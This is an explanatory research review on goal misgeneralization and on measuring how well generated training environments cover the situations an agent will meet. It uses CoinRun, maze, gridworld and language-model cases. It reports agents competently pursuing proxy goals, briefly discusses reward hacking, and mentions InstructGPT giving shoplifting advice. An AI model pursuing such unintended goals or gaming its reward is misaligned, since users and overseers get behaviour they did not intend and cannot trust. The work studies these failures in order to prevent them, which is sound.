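# Measuring the coverage of generated training environments to anticipate goal misgeneralization

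## Generated training environments and how agents come to pursue the wrong goal

Developers train many AI agents in simulated environments that a computer program or another AI model generates in bulk. If some kind of situation is missing from those environments, or very rare, the agent may become skilled at pursuing a goal its designers never intended, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. The fault stays hidden until that situation comes up in use. Games researchers have a method for describing what a level-generating program tends to produce, called *expressive range analysis*. They sample many levels, score each on a few chosen measurements, and plot the results. The method needs no trained agent, so developers could in principle use it to spot the risk before spending money on training.

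### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an *agent*, now usually a neural network, learns by trial and error. It observes its surroundings and picks an action, the surroundings change in response, and it receives a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed so far. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards it collects over an attempt, with later rewards counting for less. For a discount factor γ a little below 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives twenty steps in adds about 0.82 to the return, so the agent does better by reaching it quickly. Training nudges the policy toward actions that preceded high returns. In this scheme, the designers' intentions can shape the agent's behavior only through the reward.

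*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses a maze game from Procgen, a suite of small arcade-like games whose levels are generated by programs. In the game, a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. To build a maze, the program starts with a grid in which walls separate every cell from its neighbours. It goes through the walls in random order and removes a wall if no route yet joins the cells on its two sides (Kruskal's algorithm, from 1956). In the finished maze, exactly one path joins any two cells. The program then places the cheese in a random cell and the mouse in another.

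One finished maze, with its walls, cheese and mouse, is a *level*. The program is the *generator*. The *training distribution* is the levels an agent meets in training, together with how often each kind occurs, and the *deployment distribution* is the same for the levels it meets afterwards. *Coverage* is how much of the relevant range of levels the training distribution contains, and how often those levels occur. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) write V(π; Λ) for the expected return of policy π, averaged over levels from the distribution Λ. Ordinary training tries to increase this average, in which a level that comes up once in a million draws has about a millionth of the weight.

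Even a small generator can produce a huge number of levels. On a five-by-five grid, the algorithm can produce 557,568,000 different arrangements of walls, which makes about 335 billion levels when combined with every placement of mouse and cheese. Changing one line of the program so that the cheese always goes in the top right corner still leaves some 13 billion levels, far more than the mouse will ever see.

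### Why developers generate environments

Agents can memorize their training levels, and the obvious remedy is a large supply of new ones. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* tested this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. The team trained nine agents: eight on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply. They then tested all nine on unfamiliar levels. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels overfitted badly, learning the details of those levels instead of how to play. Some overfitting remained even at 16,000. The agent with the unlimited supply did best, after seeing roughly 2 million levels once each, which is too many to design by hand.

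Building training environments by hand costs even more for agents based on language models. Barber and Denain describe these environments in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, drawing on interviews with 18 people in the industry. The environment determines which actions the model can take and what effect they have, a task sets an objective, and a grader scores the attempt. In one of their examples, the environment is a replica of Airbnb and the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in some city on given dates. One such task, in its starting state, corresponds to one maze in the mouse example. Their interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000. A website replica costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product like Slack can reach $300,000. Agents often can't practise on the real service either. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in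 *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, list cost, safety and privacy among the obstacles, and add that hand-built simulations cover a limited range of scenarios.

Language models now write many training environments. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used one to produce 1,000 working applications with 10,000 tasks, at about $57 per hundred samples. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a lab's report on its own model, describes an agent that built 1,827 environments for training the model. The pipeline in *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) turned existing software projects into another 10,159. Anyone can learn how the maze program places the cheese by reading its code, but a language model has no such line of code to read. The practical way to learn what it tends to produce is to look at a large sample.

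### The coin at the end of the level

In ordinary CoinRun the coin is always at the end of the level, including in all 2 million levels that OpenAI's best agent encountered. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels of this kind, with the coin at the right-hand end, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still ran and jumped competently, but they mostly ignored the coin and carried on to the end. The designers intended and rewarded getting the coin, which is the *true goal*. The agents seem to have learned something more like "go right", which always earned the same reward as getting the coin during training. A goal that differs from the true goal but calls for much the same behaviour in most training levels is a *proxy goal*.

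Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal there. Langosco and colleagues define it formally by comparing two explanations of τ, a record of the agent's behaviour in the new environment. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of τ if it came from something pursuing a reward function, averaged over many candidate reward functions, and let p_dev(τ) be its probability if it came from a device, meaning a policy that is not optimizing anything. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is, on average, greater than p_dev(τ). *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition does not specify how low the reward must be.

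*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term in a way meant to apply outside reinforcement learning too. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system has the abilities the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some unintended goal and inconsistent with the intended one. "Goal" here means a pattern in behaviour, so the network need not represent the goal internally or want anything.

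### Incompetence and bad rewards

A mouse that walks into walls has also failed, but it isn't competently pursuing any goal. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability generalization. Shah and colleagues show both this and goal misgeneralization in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they left its view alone but replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and collected so many penalties that it scored worse than if it had done nothing.

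Langosco and colleagues name a varied training environment as a precondition of goal misgeneralization, because an agent that has only memorized sequences of moves fails when anything changes, rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal. The varied levels that fixed overfitting in CoinRun therefore also produced agents capable enough to navigate to the wrong place.

People also confuse goal misgeneralization with the effects of a badly written reward. If the designers had rewarded the mouse for every step it spent near the cheese, a mouse that circled the cheese forever would be doing exactly what the reward encouraged, and the mistake would be in the reward. This is usually called specification gaming or reward hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* cites a formal version by Skalse and colleagues from 2022, in which a written reward is hackable if one policy can score higher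 than another on the written reward but lower on the true reward. The term "proxy" can add to the confusion, because the reward-hacking literature uses it for the reward that the designers wrote down. In goal misgeneralization, the written reward is correct. CoinRun rewards the agent only for getting the coin, and nothing in the code tells it to go right.

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important mark of an environment's quality, and one founder spoke of needing many rounds of checking for it. But even a flawless grader doesn't prevent an agent from learning a proxy goal. Suppose the Airbnb listings in every generated task happened to be sorted from cheapest to most expensive. An agent that learned to pick the first match would satisfy the grader exactly as often as one that learned to pick the cheapest match. Every grade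 would be correct, and an inspector who checked the tasks one at a time could pass them all, because the flaw is a pattern across the whole collection. Checks on whole collections are less developed than checks on individual tasks. Li and colleagues judge that methods for testing the correctness of generated environments are well established, but that the diversity of these environments remains under-researched.

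### What a warning before training would need

A description of a generator's output, made before training, can sometimes show that the training levels will leave two goals indistinguishable. For the altered maze program, plotting the position of the cheese in a thousand sampled levels would show it in the same corner every time. To be useful more widely, such a warning needs a measurement that captures the difference between the goals, a threshold for when levels that distinguish them are too rare, and a way to tell which goal the agent will adopt.

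The measurement is easy to get wrong because a researcher has to choose which features to measure. The maze generator that scatters the cheese and the one that always puts it in the corner build their walls in the same way, so the number of dead ends, the length of the corridors and every other statistic of the walls have the same distribution in both. A researcher who plotted those statistics would see two matching clouds of points, each with plenty of variety, and might be reassured. Measuring the distance from the cheese to the corner would immediately separate the two generators, but that measurement is obvious only to someone who already suspects the corner matters. Even with misbehaving agents to study, Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to determine whether the CoinRun agents were heading right or heading for the tall wall that had always stood next to the coin. Before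 training there is no misbehaviour to study, and a proxy goal that nobody has thought of may not show up in any of the chosen measurements.

Rare levels are harder to judge than missing ones. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one level out of a thousand. If the best possible return in a level is 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner averages at most 0.001 below perfect. Training seldom gets that close to perfect, so it may never correct the mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small grid-world games by varying the share of *distinguishing levels*, those in which pursuing the proxy goal can score clearly worse on the true goal. With ordinary training on a fixed distribution, agents misgeneralized in two of the games unless the share was at least about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent it. That tenfold difference between such similar games is a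 good reason not to apply a cut-off from one setting to another.

Even with the right measurement and a well-founded threshold, we would know only that the wrong goal is possible, not whether the agent will adopt it. The theory that Abdel Sadek and colleagues develop is deliberately limited to possibility and does not model the network's *inductive bias*, its built-in lean toward some solutions over others. When two policies do equally well in training, Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome to that bias and to chance, such as the random numbers used to set the network's starting weights. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the true goal when they rest on simpler features or bring rewards more often along the way. A plot of levels shows little of this, since two networks of different design could train on the same mazes and learn different goals. *Understanding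 Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks how to predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations from its training history and its behaviour in familiar ones, but neither exists before training starts.

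## Documented cases and what was missing from each training set

The best-known cases of goal misgeneralization date from 2021 and 2022 and involve small agents in simple games. They are still the standard examples, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains the idea with the CoinRun agent. Because the games are small, we know exactly how the training levels differed from the test levels. For each case, we can therefore work out which measurement of the training levels would have revealed the problem.

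### How often the CoinRun agent misses the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues first reported the CoinRun experiment in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an early version of the paper that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. They trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, and then tested it with the coin in a random but reachable place. They kept separate counts of episodes in which the agent died or got stuck and episodes in which it reached the end of the level without the coin.

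A count of missed coins needs a baseline, because an agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them as it moves right. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also tested their agent with an invisible coin. The agent earned nearly the same reward, which suggests it was hitting coins by accident on its way to the end of the level.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent trained in the same way and tested on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference is too large to be luck over so many levels, but the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could easily account for it without any attempt to reach the coin. One screenshot in the paper shows the agent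 jumping against the right-hand wall, where it stays permanently, with the coin visible behind it.

An agent corrected with a proprietary method from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, reached 71.70%, which roughly indicates how well a coin-seeking agent can do on these levels. The ordinary agent's improvement over the script was less than a quarter of the corrected agent's. Armstrong and colleagues scored their agents differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of failure rates aren't comparable.

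Measuring the coin's horizontal position as a fraction of the level's length would have exposed the constant, because the result would have been 1 in every training level. This was part of OpenAI's original CoinRun design and was not intended to mislead the agent. Koch and colleagues only had to move the coin in the test.

The same plot would not have shown which wrong goal to expect, because the coin was always both on the right and next to the end wall. For the 2022 version of the paper, the team examined the two parts of the agent separately. The *actor* picks the actions, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images from CoinRun levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference to it. The team then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the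 wall, so an actor seeking the highest estimate would have stopped there. Instead, the agent went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got that far. The same gap in the training levels had led the actor and the critic to learn different proxies.

### How little variety it took

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The more often they moved the coin, the less often the agent ran past it in the test. Moving it in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 in a set of 100,000, was enough to reduce these failures sharply.

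Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could move instead of how often it moved. When they spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. They used a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged over ten training runs, so the result doesn't depend on a quirk of one set-up. They placed the coins at intervals of a tenth of the level's length, so the rightmost 20% seems to have meant just three positions, at 80%, 90% and 100% of the way along.

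The risk is hard to read directly off a plot of coin positions. A histogram for Shah and colleagues' training levels would be empty for the first four-fifths of the level. One for Koch and colleagues' 2% training set would show a huge spike at the right and a barely visible scatter everywhere else. Both training sets largely fixed the problem, even though most people would say they poorly covered a test in which the coin can be anywhere. Both included some levels in which the agent could miss the coin by running to the end, and once it had trained on those, it didn't need examples of every position it would meet later.

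### Cheese in the corner, and a mouse that is merely lost

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger suggested the maze experiment. Koch and colleagues changed the Procgen maze so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner, trained an agent on it, and then tested the agent in the original maze, where the cheese is placed randomly. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner. The experimenters had fixed the cheese's position themselves, but measuring its distance from that corner would have revealed the problem, because the distance was always zero in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later rebuilt this task and the keys-and-chests game described below as small grid worlds.

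The team also used the maze behaviour as a model for checking the formal definition of goal misgeneralization. The definition compares how well a system's behaviour is explained by treating it as a goal-seeking agent and by treating it as a mere device. For the 2022 version, the team scripted several kinds of path on a 20-by-20 grid. One kind always took the shortest route to the old goal location, wherever the real goal was. Another imitated a policy that had memorized a single route. From an unfamiliar starting point it moved at random, and it followed the old route only if it crossed it. The formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that the paths to the old goal came from an agent, and 0.0674 for the wandering paths. This test used scripts with known answers on a small grid, and the team acknowledges that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

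The distinction between goal misgeneralization and capability failure matters when people look for new cases. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trains an agent to reach a goal in a small grid game without stepping in lava. The goal and the lava stayed in fixed places during training, and the agent got stuck when they moved. Marton treats this as goal misgeneralization and retrains the agent with randomized positions. The fixed layout was certainly a gap in the training levels, but getting stuck looks more like a capability failure. Measuring coverage might catch both kinds of problem without showing which one occurred.

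### When the gap is in a combination of features

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent walks through a maze picking up keys. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward, but collecting keys earns nothing. Koch and colleagues trained the agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys and tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests.

Each key opens one chest, so with 5 keys and 10 chests an agent can open 5 chests, and every key it finds lets it earn one more reward. With 10 keys and 5 chests, it can still open only 5, so half the keys are useless and fetching them delays the rewards. In this second setting, the trained agent regularly went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and its average return was much lower than in training. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the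 top of the screen.

Unlike "go right" in CoinRun, "collect keys" was not a perfect substitute for the true goal, because an agent that never visited a chest would have earned nothing. Koch and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. In the 2022 version of the paper, they suggest that keys were an attractive proxy because the agent encountered them more often than it earned rewards.

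The ratio of keys to chests is the revealing measurement. Counting either object alone could have been misleading. If some levels had 3 keys and others had 12, coverage would look adequate in a histogram of keys, even though chests outnumbered keys in every level.

Shah and colleagues give a toy example of the same difficulty that is small enough to check by hand. A flight-booking assistant has to work out what a customer wants from two past choices. It scores each flight by adding up its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, each multiplied by a weight. The customer's real weights are −1 for cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for a night flight, so she likes cheap, direct, daytime flights. Both times, though, she had only one direct flight to choose from, and it left at night:

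| Choice | Flight | Score with the real weights (−1, −5, −3) | Score with other weights (1, −5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Direct, night, cost 7 (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| First | One stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| First | One stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| Second | Direct, night, cost 8 (chosen) | −11 | 10 |
| Second | One stop, night, cost 5 | −13 | 2 |
| Second | One stop, day, cost 7 | −12 | 2 |

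The weights in the last column predict both of her choices perfectly, but they describe someone who likes paying more and flying at night. An assistant that learns these weights will book her an expensive night flight as soon as it can choose between two direct ones. The examples vary in price and departure time, but none offers a choice between flights with the same number of stops. Only a measurement that compares the options within each choice would show this gap.

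### Gaps outside the layout

A generator can vary level layouts thoroughly and still leave a gap elsewhere in its coverage. In Monster Gridworld, a game built by Shah and colleagues, the agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The sensible strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

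Some agents were trained in 25-step episodes, where monsters were nearly always present. In a 200-step test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained in 200-step episodes. Their learned goal was somewhere between the right one and "always prefer shields". Agents trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained in 200-step episodes, because 100 steps was long enough to experience a grid without monsters.

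Inspecting the starting grids could not have revealed this gap, because the grids were of the same kind in every condition. Comparing the episode lengths in training and testing would have revealed it. A more direct measurement is the share of time steps with no monsters left. But the agent removes the monsters, so a developer has to let a reasonably competent agent play to measure this share, which gives up one of the main advantages of describing a generator's output before training.

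Tree Gridworld goes further and has no separate training levels to measure. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and keeps learning in the same world without ever starting over. When fewer than ten trees are standing, the chance of a new one growing depends on n, the number left:

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

The chance that a new tree grows is about 0.29 with nine trees standing, about 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. At first the agent was too clumsy to do much damage, so there were usually ten trees, and getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Its experience so far therefore didn't distinguish "chop as fast as possible" from "chop sustainably". As it became skilled, it typically cut down every tree and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to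 zero, the forest never came back. A running count of the trees would have shown that the agent had hardly ever experienced scarcity, but this was because it was unskilled, and it ran into scarcity at about the same time as it became skilled.

In the case that Shah and colleagues call Cultural Transmission, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner. The terrain, the generated obstacles and the correct order varied between episodes, and the partner sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent also had to remember the route. But training never included a partner that went the wrong way. When the partner did so in the test, the agent kept following, even though it observed its past rewards and so had the information that it was going wrong.

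The measure needed here is the share of the partner's visits that were correct, which was 100% in training. Measuring only hills and obstacles would have shown plenty of variety. The agent's original developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners, which would change that share without changing the terrain.

### Language models

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, without training it. They gave it a prompt with ten worked examples in which a user asked for the value of an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6, and the computer asked for the unknown values before answering. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked a needless question before answering, such as "What's 6?" for 6 + 2. A count of the unknowns in each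 example would have shown a single value, two. The test included three other values and only one caused a failure, so most of the missing values were again harmless.

A closer counterpart to the game-playing agents is the language model in *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It had 7 billion parameters, could search the web or run Python code, and was trained with reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from code. Every factual question carried a cue, such as a tag resembling a reference number from a web index. After training, the researchers put the same cue on maths problems. On a set of school-level problems, the model searched the web 40.1% of the time with the tag and 0.9% without it. A model trained without cues showed a difference of less than 2 percentage points.

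To see how much variety would prevent this, Yang and colleagues changed the share of cued training questions that were factual. The cue in these runs was an instruction about how to format the answer:

| Cued training questions that called for a search | Extra searches on hard maths problems (percentage points) | Extra searches on school-level problems (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
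| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The habit of searching needlessly was still strong with one counterexample in five, and disappeared only with three in ten. In CoinRun, one in fifty made a large difference. This is probably partly because the CoinRun agent gets no reward if it runs past the coin, whereas a model that searches needlessly can ignore the results and still answer correctly. Despite all the extra searches, accuracy on the school-level problems was 83.0% with the web-index tag, compared with 84.4% without it. Training was also very short, at 30 steps of 64 questions each, or roughly two passes through the training set.

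For the same reason, this is a borderline case of goal misgeneralization, and Yang and colleagues call it a spurious correlation. The model mostly still achieves the intended goal if that goal is only to answer correctly, but it has learned something else if the goal is to search only when needed, which the original reward did not require. The team removed the habit by subtracting half a point from the reward for every tool call that another language model judged unnecessary.

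Their most useful result for measuring training sets may be a case where the model did not misgeneralize. The team reversed the experiment by attaching programming cues, such as a notebook header, to all the maths problems, which left the same statistical gap in the training set. Yet the cues increased the use of Python on factual questions by at most about 5 points, much as in a model trained without them. Yang and colleagues note that during training the model improved from about 45% to 75% correct on factual questions but hardly improved at maths. It seems to have associated the cue only with a tool it had learned to use well. The meaning of the cue also mattered, because programming cues attached to the factual questions added no more than 3.5 points of needless searching. A plot of cues against question types would show an equally large gap in all of these experiments, but the effect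 ranged from nothing to 39 points. The exact figures may not hold up, since the experiments used one model and a single training run per condition, but the contrast is large.

### Planted gaps are easy to name afterwards

In nearly all of these cases, the experimenters chose the gap in training. They moved the cheese to the corner, cut the episodes to 25 steps or attached a tag to every factual question, and then built a test around that feature, so it is easy to name the right measurement afterwards. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that examples designed to fail give little information about how likely such failures are in practice. They would like someone to estimate what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training lead to a wrong goal when they change. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* is more systematic, with over 100 training histories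 and more than 250 test environments, but its maze agents tended to follow an object's shape, whereas an earlier agent from Koch and colleagues had followed colour.

Cultural Transmission is the clearest exception. Another team had trained that agent for its own purposes, and Shah and colleagues learned of the problem from a researcher outside their group. They offer one more possible case from outside the laboratory, InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues do not settle which of two explanations is correct. The training may have included so few harmful requests that giving an informative answer was nearly always right, in which case the share of harmful requests would have been the number to check. But OpenAI had told its raters to put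 helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have rewarded answers like this one.

Before training, a developer would see many features that never vary and have no test results to show which ones matter. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right, but the agent also always started at the left, and there was never more than one coin. Some constant features are so ordinary that nobody would think to record them. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, whose user always met friends in restaurants. The assistant learns to book restaurants when it should have learned to arrange whatever the user prefers. A measurement of the training data could have caught this only if someone in 2019 had recorded whether there was a pandemic during each example.

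## Which gaps in coverage leave room for a wrong goal

Every generator keeps many features constant, and most of these gaps are harmless. In the formal account by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a gap is dangerous when an agent with the wrong goal would have lost reward in the missing or rare levels.

### Levels as settings

In the theory, an environment is a set of rules with some settings left open (an *underspecified Markov decision process*). A level, written θ, fills in those settings, which determine where an episode can start and how the world responds to each action. In the game where an agent follows a partner to coloured spheres, the level includes how the partner behaves as well as the layout of walls, and it can also include the length of an episode.

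The theory separates goals from the environment, so we can score the same behaviour in the same level under two different goals. V_true(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ under the true goal, and V_proxy(π; θ) is its expected return under the proxy goal. The agent trains only on the true goal's reward, and we use the proxy's score only for analysis. The basic version of the theory assumes that the agent can tell which level it is in, as a mouse can when it sees the whole maze.

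### When a level distinguishes two goals

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that maximizes V_proxy(π; θ) also maximizes V_true(π; θ). Training in such a level cannot discourage an agent from maximizing the proxy, because doing so also achieves the highest possible V_true.

A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that maximizes V_proxy(π; θ) falls short of the best possible V_true by more than C. When C is above zero, levels with a smaller shortfall belong to neither class.

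In the maze where the proxy is "go to the top left corner", an episode ends when the mouse gets the cheese. The levels sort as follows:

| Where the cheese is | What a mouse that wants only the corner can do | Class |
|---|---|---|
| In the corner | Take the shortest path there, which is also the shortest path to the cheese | Non-distinguishing |
| Behind walls, out of reach | Anything, since no mouse can earn a reward | Non-distinguishing |
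| Away from the route to the corner | Go to the corner and stay there without the cheese | Distinguishing |
| On the only route to the corner | Run into the cheese on the way, or give up on the corner and avoid it | Distinguishing |

The second row shows that the definitions treat the two goals differently. If the mouse can reach the corner but not the cheese, wandering aimlessly scores as well as possible on the true goal and badly on the proxy. Despite this difference in scores, the level doesn't penalize running to the corner.

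In the last row, one policy that is optimal for the proxy fails, but in practice a mouse heading for the corner would probably reach the cheese and collect the reward. This is why the full name of the class is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing", and why a count of distinguishing levels can overstate how much correction the agent gets.

Sorting levels exactly also requires working out the best behaviour in each one. To find the best return in one keys-and-chests level with three keys and ten chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had a program compare 21,600 orders of collecting them. To classify levels, they instead used the numbers of keys and chests, or whether the cheese was in the corner. These shortcuts are close but not exact. In about 7% of the maze levels they generated as distinguishing, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese.

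### The theorem

Training stops before an agent is perfect, so let ε be the largest gap we will tolerate between the agent's average return in training and the best possible average. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in the training distribution, and β their share in the deployment distribution, with β larger than α. All other levels in both distributions are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

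Scale returns so that they lie between 0 and 1. Theorem 1 then says that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π with all three of these properties:

1. In training it is within ε of the best: V_true(π; Λ_train) ≥ max V_true(·; Λ_train) − ε.
2. In deployment it is optimal for the proxy: V_proxy(π; Λ_deploy) = max V_proxy(·; Λ_deploy).
3. In deployment it falls short on the true goal by more than βC: V_true(π; Λ_deploy) < max V_true(·; Λ_deploy) − βC.

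The proof builds the policy level by level. In each distinguishing level, the policy follows behaviour that is optimal for the proxy but loses more than C on the true goal, which exists by definition. In every other level, it follows any behaviour that is optimal for the proxy. Because the agent can see which level it is in, a single policy can combine these choices, and it is optimal for the proxy in every level.

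In training, this policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1, the whole range of possible returns, in the distinguishing ones. The distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels, so the policy's average loss is at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is more than βC.

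Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing (α = 0.01), training can stop within 0.05 of perfect (ε = 0.05), and 95% of deployment levels are distinguishing (β = 0.95). A mouse that follows the proxy scores 1 in ordinary levels and 0 in distinguishing ones, where a perfect mouse would score 1. The definition requires a loss strictly greater than C, and no loss can exceed 1, so C must be below 1. This example uses C = 0.9.

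In training, the mouse averages 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, which is well within the tolerance, so it would look like an excellent agent to someone watching the training score. In deployment, it averages 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. The theorem guarantees a shortfall of more than 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the actual shortfall is 0.95.

### How much a mistake costs

The condition α ≤ ε assumes the worst case, in which an agent that follows the proxy can lose all of its reward in a distinguishing level. If it loses L on average in these levels, its average loss in training is αL, and the wrong goal fits within the tolerance whenever αL ≤ ε. If L is only 0.1 and ε is still 0.05, this holds until more than half of all training levels are distinguishing.

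Mild mistakes therefore need much more coverage than severe ones. In the keys-and-chests game that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, the discount factor was 0.999, so a twenty-step detour for useless keys reduces the value of the next chest by only about 2%. The language model that Yang and colleagues studied is a more extreme case, since its needless web searches barely reduced its accuracy. By this arithmetic, almost no share of counterexamples, however large, would have been enough to stop the searches.

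The tolerance ε is hard to use for a warning before training because its value isn't known yet. It depends on the difficulty of the task, the training algorithm and the training budget. Abdel Sadek and colleagues observed the effect of the budget in a maze with a piece of cheese and a dish, where the proxy is to go to the dish. When the two were apart in one training level in a thousand, agents still went for the dish after 200 million steps but gradually stopped as training continued. When such levels were rarer, agents were much less reliable even after 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training. A developer could roughly estimate ε from earlier runs on similar tasks.

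### Share and variety

Given the theorem, a generator's output is better described by α, the share of levels that distinguish a particular pair of goals, than by its general variety. For example, the maze program that always puts the cheese in the corner can make about 13 billion levels, but its α is exactly zero for the corner proxy because none of those levels distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner.

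At the other extreme, a generator could make only two levels, identical except that the cheese is in the top left corner in one and in the opposite corner in the other. This generator has almost no variety, but if the two levels come up equally often, α is 0.5, and an agent that always ran to the top left would fail half the time. Developers still need variety to keep an agent from memorizing its levels, but they can't predict from variety which goal a competent agent will pursue.

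The same generator can also have very different values of α for different proxies. Suppose a program places the cheese throughout the maze but always on the dish. Almost every level with reachable cheese then distinguishes the intended goal from the corner proxy, but no level distinguishes it from the dish proxy. A histogram of cheese positions would show wide coverage, yet the agent could still learn to go to the dish rather than the cheese.

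α can only be measured for a specified proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't need to know the proxy, because the training methods they recommend look for levels where the current agent does badly, whatever the reason. But to measure α before training, someone has to propose a proxy, such as the dish.

### Room for a wrong goal is not a prediction

Theorem 1 establishes only that training could accept a bad policy. The same levels can lead to different goals, as an experiment with the dish shows. The agent sees the maze as a stack of yes-or-no grids, each marking one kind of thing, such as the walls or the mouse. In the main experiments, six identical grids showed the position of the dish and only one showed the cheese, which made the dish easier to learn as a goal. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues cut the six grids to one, ordinary training became fairly robust even with few distinguishing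 levels. With more copies, agents became much more likely to pursue the dish. The mazes and α were the same throughout, so no measurement of the mazes could have revealed the difference.

The order of training can also matter, and a training distribution doesn't capture it because it only describes how often each level occurs. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* trained agents on two goals in succession and found that, when the goals shared a feature such as a colour, swapping the order could significantly change what the agents ended up preferring.

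One attempt to go beyond possibility comes from Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, who analyse an idealized learner that trades performance against simplicity. They measure a policy's complexity by a number λ, which is lower when more of the neighbouring settings of the network perform about equally well. After n attempts, the learner can still prefer a simple policy to a better but more complex one if

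λ_better − λ_simple > (n / log n) × δG

where δG is how much worse the simple policy's average return is. For a mouse that runs to the corner, δG shrinks along with α. Take a complexity gap of 300. If δG is 0.1, the learner switches to the better policy after about 31,000 attempts. If δG is 0.01, it takes about 386,000. On this view, rare distinguishing levels delay the right goal, possibly until after training has ended.

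Elliott and colleagues then trained real networks on an open grid, with the cheese in the top left corner in some episodes and in a random cell in the rest. Even with random placement in 60% of episodes, a typical agent first moved up or left at random. It then spent a long time heading for the corner, taking the cheese if it was on the way, and only later learned to go straight to the cheese. The average estimate of λ rose from 28 to 126 to 329 over these three stages, which is where the gap of 300 comes from. If training had stopped in the middle stage, the agent would have had the wrong goal despite many counterexamples. The resemblance to the idealized learner is encouraging, but nobody has yet worked out exactly how the formula relates to how networks train.

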